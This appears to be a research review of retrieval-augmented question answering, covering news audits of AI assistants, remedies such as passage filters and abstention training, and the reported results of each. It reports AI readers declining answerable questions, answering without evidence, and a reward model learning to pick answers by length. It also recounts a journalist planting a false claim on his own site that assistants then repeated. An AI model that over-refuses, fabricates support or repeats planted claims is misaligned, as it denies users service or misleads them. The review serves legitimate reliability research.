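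Many of these faults are not suggestibility. An assistant can give a correct answer with a missing or wrong citation, or invent a detail that no page contains. An outdated answer may come from following an old page or from ignoring a new one. How well an assistant does also depends heavily on the measure. Gemini had the second-lowest rate of false claims that NewsGuard reported in August 2025, but 76% of its responses in the broadcasters' study had a significant problem, mostly because of sourcing. The other three assistants had sourcing problems in fewer than 25% of their responses.

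ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, from February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The 37% figure presumably covers only part of the later study, since the overall rate was 45%.

The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome. Assistants use their journalism and can damage their reputations by misquoting it. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. Journalists may judge errors about their own work strictly, though this doesn't invalidate the findings.

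### An invented hot-dog champion

Testing with an invented claim avoids one of the problems with audits, because an assistant is very unlikely to produce the claim without having found the page that makes it. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain ran such a test by publishing an article on his own website that called him a world-champion competitive hot-dog eater. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating the claim by the next day.

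The test does not measure context bias, because the models had no correct answer to give up and there was little else for a retriever to find. But the claim still deserved doubt, because someone who would call himself a champion whether or not it was true provides almost no evidence by doing so. An assistant could at least have attributed the claim to Germain's own site. He makes a similar point in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, where he says that a search engine shows people the page a boast comes from, so they can suspect bias.

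This demonstration covered one topic and one website, so it cannot provide a general error rate. Google has since updated its written spam policies to include attempts to manipulate AI answers, though it says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced.

Google had faced a similar problem in May 2024, soon after it introduced AI Overviews, which are generated summaries above its search results, to users across the United States. One summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit, and another recommended eating rocks, based on a satirical article. Google replied that few serious pages address such questions, and it limited the use of satire and user-written posts in the summaries. Like the spam policy, those limits affect which pages reach the reader but not how the reader handles a joke that gets through.

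## Trials of remedies

Google's limits on satire and user-written posts change which pages reach the reader. Other remedies filter passages, train the reader to handle misleading ones, or withhold answers that look unreliable. All of them prevent some wrong answers and lose some right ones, so judging them fairly requires counting both. In GRAB-RAG, for example, checking each answer against the reader's memory blocked most answers from misleading passages but also rejected half of the right answers from good passages.

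### Risk and coverage

Suppose a reader answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. It gives each answer a confidence score, and the system releases only answers that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| Moderate | 65 | 15 | 80% | 19% |
| Strict | 46 | 4 | 50% | 8% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The moderate threshold prevents 15 wrong answers and loses 5 right ones. Withholding 20 answers at random would prevent about 6 wrong answers and lose about 14 right ones, so the confidence score identifies wrong answers better than chance. The strict threshold prevents 11 more errors than the moderate one but loses 19 more right answers. It is the better choice only if avoiding one error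 is worth more than about 1.7 right answers, which may be true for questions about drug doses but probably not for questions about library opening times.

Two systems are comparable only at the same coverage, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage. It also reports the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area is better.

Risk, the share of released answers that are wrong, can be misleading on its own because a system can lower it by answering very few questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a filter with a threshold of 0.85 released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions, and both were right, so its risk was zero. A selector that had learned when to answer covered 20.9% of the questions at a risk of 11.3%. On a set of Google questions, the same selector had a risk of 33.8% at the same threshold, so a threshold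 of 0.85 does not guarantee that 85% of the released answers are right.

### Filtering out irrelevant passages

An early remedy for distractors came from Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They used a small entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another:

1. The reader answers the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it.
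2. The entailment model estimates whether the passage supports the answer that the reader gave with it.
3. If the estimate is at least 50%, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise it uses the closed-book answer.

One question was who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. The search returned a page about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played Cooper Barrett. The reader, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, answered correctly closed-book but incorrectly when given the page. The page doesn't support any answer to the question, so the filter should restore the closed-book answer.

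The table gives that model's scores out of 100 on four sets of questions.

| Question set | No passage | Top search result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |

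The filter undid all the damage from random passages. But on 2WikiMQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages, it also removed 16 of the 24 points that the top search result had added. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of cases in which a passage had helped even though the entailment model rated its support as low. The entailment model was wrong in about half of them. In some of the others, the reader had probably combined the passage with its own memory, so the passage alone did not support the right answer.

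### Training on good and bad passages

The same researchers kept much more of the benefit by training the reader. They fine-tuned the Llama model on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, giving it the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage with equal probability. The target was always the right answer, so the model had to learn when a passage was worth using. 500 or fewer examples were enough for each of two sets of multi-step questions.

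On Natural Questions, the reader trained with some bad passages scored 45.7 with the top search result and 33.8 with a random passage. A version trained and tested without passages scored 34.1, so random passages did almost no harm. A third version, trained only on top results, scored 46.3 with the top result but 31.4 with a random passage. Including bad passages in training therefore raised the score by 2.4 points with a random passage and lowered it by 0.6 with the top result, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

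Later work trained readers on harder distractors. Amiraz and colleagues used those that scored highest on their measure, and report up to 7.5% higher accuracy than with conventional training data. Stronger models may need such training less. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) compared four training strategies and found that the differences between them shrank as the models improved, which it attributes partly to the stronger models' better-calibrated confidence. The smaller differences do not mean that distractors have stopped causing errors, since even the largest Llama that Amiraz and colleagues tested lost accuracy to hard ones.

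These methods train a reader to ignore passages that do not answer the question. A page that dates the Tarnwick library to 1921 does answer it, so a reader trained to use relevant passages would probably use that page. The entailment filter would also keep the page, because it fully supports the answer "1921".

### Choosing which answers to release

Joren and colleagues left the reader unchanged and built a separate step that decides whether to release its answer. This step combines a sufficiency label with the reader's confidence:

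1. The reader answers with the passages and estimates the probability that it is right. An open model generates 20 answers and then judges several times whether they are correct. A commercial model, for which so many queries would be expensive, states its two likeliest answers with a probability for each.
2. A separate 24-billion-parameter model labels the context as sufficient (1) or insufficient (0). It reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and one sufficient chunk is enough.
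3. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the two signals to predict whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system abstains if the predicted risk is too high. The operator sets that limit.

With confidence c and sufficiency label s, the third step has the form

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s))

where the weights come from examples with known answers. Take invented weights of 2, −4 and −1, and a limit of 0.25. An answer with confidence 0.7 has a predicted risk of 0.14 if the context is sufficient and 0.31 if it is not, so the system releases it only in the first case. At confidence 0.9, the predicted risk is 0.17 even with insufficient context, and the system releases the answer.

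The method raised the share of released answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA at about 70% coverage, and over 10% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma on the same dataset at the strictest settings. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, where the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma's low confidence probably already identified most of the errors there, since it got only 18.4% of the questions right.

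Since a false passage can be sufficient, the 1921 page would earn a label of 1 and make the system more willing to release the false date. *SURE-RAG* (2026) goes some way towards fixing this by checking every passage against the proposed answer. A small model estimates whether each passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither, and a classifier combines the results. The system answers only if the classifier's verdict is "supported" and the score

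s = P(supported) − β · u

reaches a threshold. Here u is a measure of uncertainty that rises when passages conflict, and β sets how heavily it counts. A second page that gives 1908 would therefore lower the score for 1921. If the false page is alone, nothing in the context contradicts it.

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested a trained evidence critic on a deliberately biased version of Natural Questions. Accuracy was 52.6% when every question was answered, 62.0% when the least confident 20% of answers were withheld, and 78.0% when the least confident half were withheld. Per 1,000 questions, withholding the first 20% prevents 170 wrong answers and loses 30 right ones. Withholding the next 30% prevents another 194 wrong answers but loses another 106 right ones, a much worse trade-off. On the same questions, withholding a standard relevance model's least confident answers hardly improved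 accuracy.

### Reading in smaller chunks

Another way to deal with distractors is to show the reader fewer pages at a time. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, ranked whole Wikipedia pages by keyword search and gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the top group first. If the model found the answer, it replied with it and named the page. If it reported that the answer was not there, it received the next group.

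| Question set | Accuracy, 100 pages at once | Accuracy, in chunks | Average pages read in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 57.2% | 57.8% | 76.8 |
| TriviaQA | 83.9% | 83.9% | 65.2 |
| HotpotQA | 51.8% | 52.0% | 70.4 |

The method's main benefit is that the model reads less. It read 23% to 35% fewer pages than when given 100 at once, while accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points. The paper's introduction reports an average reduction of over 50% in tokens, which fits a comparison with 200 pages better than one with 100.

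Chunked reading depends on the model declining to answer when a group of pages lacks the answer. Gemini did this poorly, giving an answer 54.3% of the time on groups without a relevant page. If errors on successive groups were independent, it would decline on two such groups in a row only about 21% of the time. When Wang and colleagues reversed the order, so that the model read an average of 3.8 groups without a relevant page before the first useful one, accuracy fell considerably. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing the model declining, made no significant difference.

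The 54.3% figure may be too high. Wang and colleagues treated a group as lacking the answer if it included no page that the dataset listed as relevant, but Kochergin and Konovalov found that such labels are often wrong. A group of 60 full Wikipedia pages may well include the answer on an unlisted page. Even so, the poor results in reverse order suggest that many of the early answers really were wrong.

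### Training readers to abstain

One possible remedy is to train a reader on examples in which the right response is "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 2,000 training examples. In one version they kept all the original answers. In the other two they replaced 400 answers with "I don't know", choosing the examples at random for one and from those with insufficient context for the other.

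| Version of Mistral | Musique: right | Musique: abstained | Musique: wrong | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know", random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

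Readers trained on "I don't know" gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than readers with no extra training, and they invented answers far more often than they abstained. The mixture of training examples may partly explain this. More than half of the HotpotQA questions had insufficient context, which would be about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples. Changing the answers to "I don't know" in 400 of them left about 720 that still taught the model to answer without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues also picked the training checkpoint with the most right answers, which favours models that rarely abstain.

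More recent methods reward abstention directly. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2026) puts a supporting passage in half of its training contexts and replaces it with distractors in the other half. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring responses more likely. A response earns 0.5 points for following the required format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. A response that wrongly claims the evidence is sufficient earns only 0.5, however good its answer.

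Zhao and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter reader trained this way on 2,000 annotated examples had higher overall accuracy than much larger models. When the evidence is insufficient, however, their model may answer from memory with a warning, and the reward does not depend on whether that answer is right, so the user is safer only if they notice the warning. Like the test of chunked reading, the method also assumes that removing the listed passages removes the answer. If the remaining passages still contain the answer, the method penalises the model for a well-supported response.

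*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for declining separately for each question. It first measures p, the fraction of the time that a search agent that never abstains gets the question right. In simplified form, declining then earns 1 − p, minus a penalty that changes from batch to batch. Ignoring the penalty, if that agent is right 80% of the time, answering earns 0.8 on average and declining earns 0.2. If it is right 10% of the time, answering earns 0.1 on average and declining earns 0.9. This should discourage blanket refusal, which a single fixed reward might encourage. But a lucky guess earns as much as a supported answer. GRACE avoids this fault by rewarding quoted evidence.

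### Training a judge of legal answers

Developers can also train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this for questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. To collect answers for the reward model to score, they gave 100 questions to four open-weight readers with 14 to 744 billion parameters and no special training for the task. In one set of prompts, each question came with the supporting passage and nine distractors. In another, it came with ten distractors, and the researchers excluded everything on the supporting passage's topic, which makes a mislabelled context less likely than in the chunked-reading test.

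| How the distractors were chosen | Declined when the answer was absent | Ideal answer when it was present |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| GloVe (older word vectors) | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| Contriever (vector search) | 76.8% | 57.5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 74.0% | 61.8% |
| Nomic (vector search) | 73.8% | 57.5% |

These readers answered without evidence about 26% of the time when given passages from a realistic search. Testing with random passages would have understated this rate, at 5%. The readers were also too cautious when they had the evidence. Given only the supporting passage, they attempted 81.2% of the questions and gave an ideal answer (supported, correct and complete) to 67.2%.

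With GloVe distractors, attempts fell by 11.0 points and ideal answers by 12.7, which suggests that most of the loss came from readers declining questions they could have answered. Franzone and colleagues instead attribute most of the loss from distractors to poorer answers.

The researchers then trained models to prefer the better of two answers to the same question. The best version of Ministral 8B picked the better answer in 84.9% of legal pairs, up from 59.3%. Much of that gain depended on evening out the lengths of the answers. Correct abstentions originally averaged about 12 tokens and the unsupported answers paired with them about 104, so a model could learn to choose answers by length instead of evidence. Training on the original legal pairs raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 22.5 after the researchers evened out the lengths.

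Ministral wrote the replacement text for both the training and the test pairs, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognise its own style. On a general benchmark without such rewriting, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.7% overall, and from 30% to 78% on pairs where the context lacked the answer. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers, with no rejected answers for comparison, added only 3.5 points on that benchmark.

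The trained models got better at judging answers, but Franzone and colleagues did not test whether they write better answers or abstain more reliably. The refusal rates in the table come from the untrained readers.
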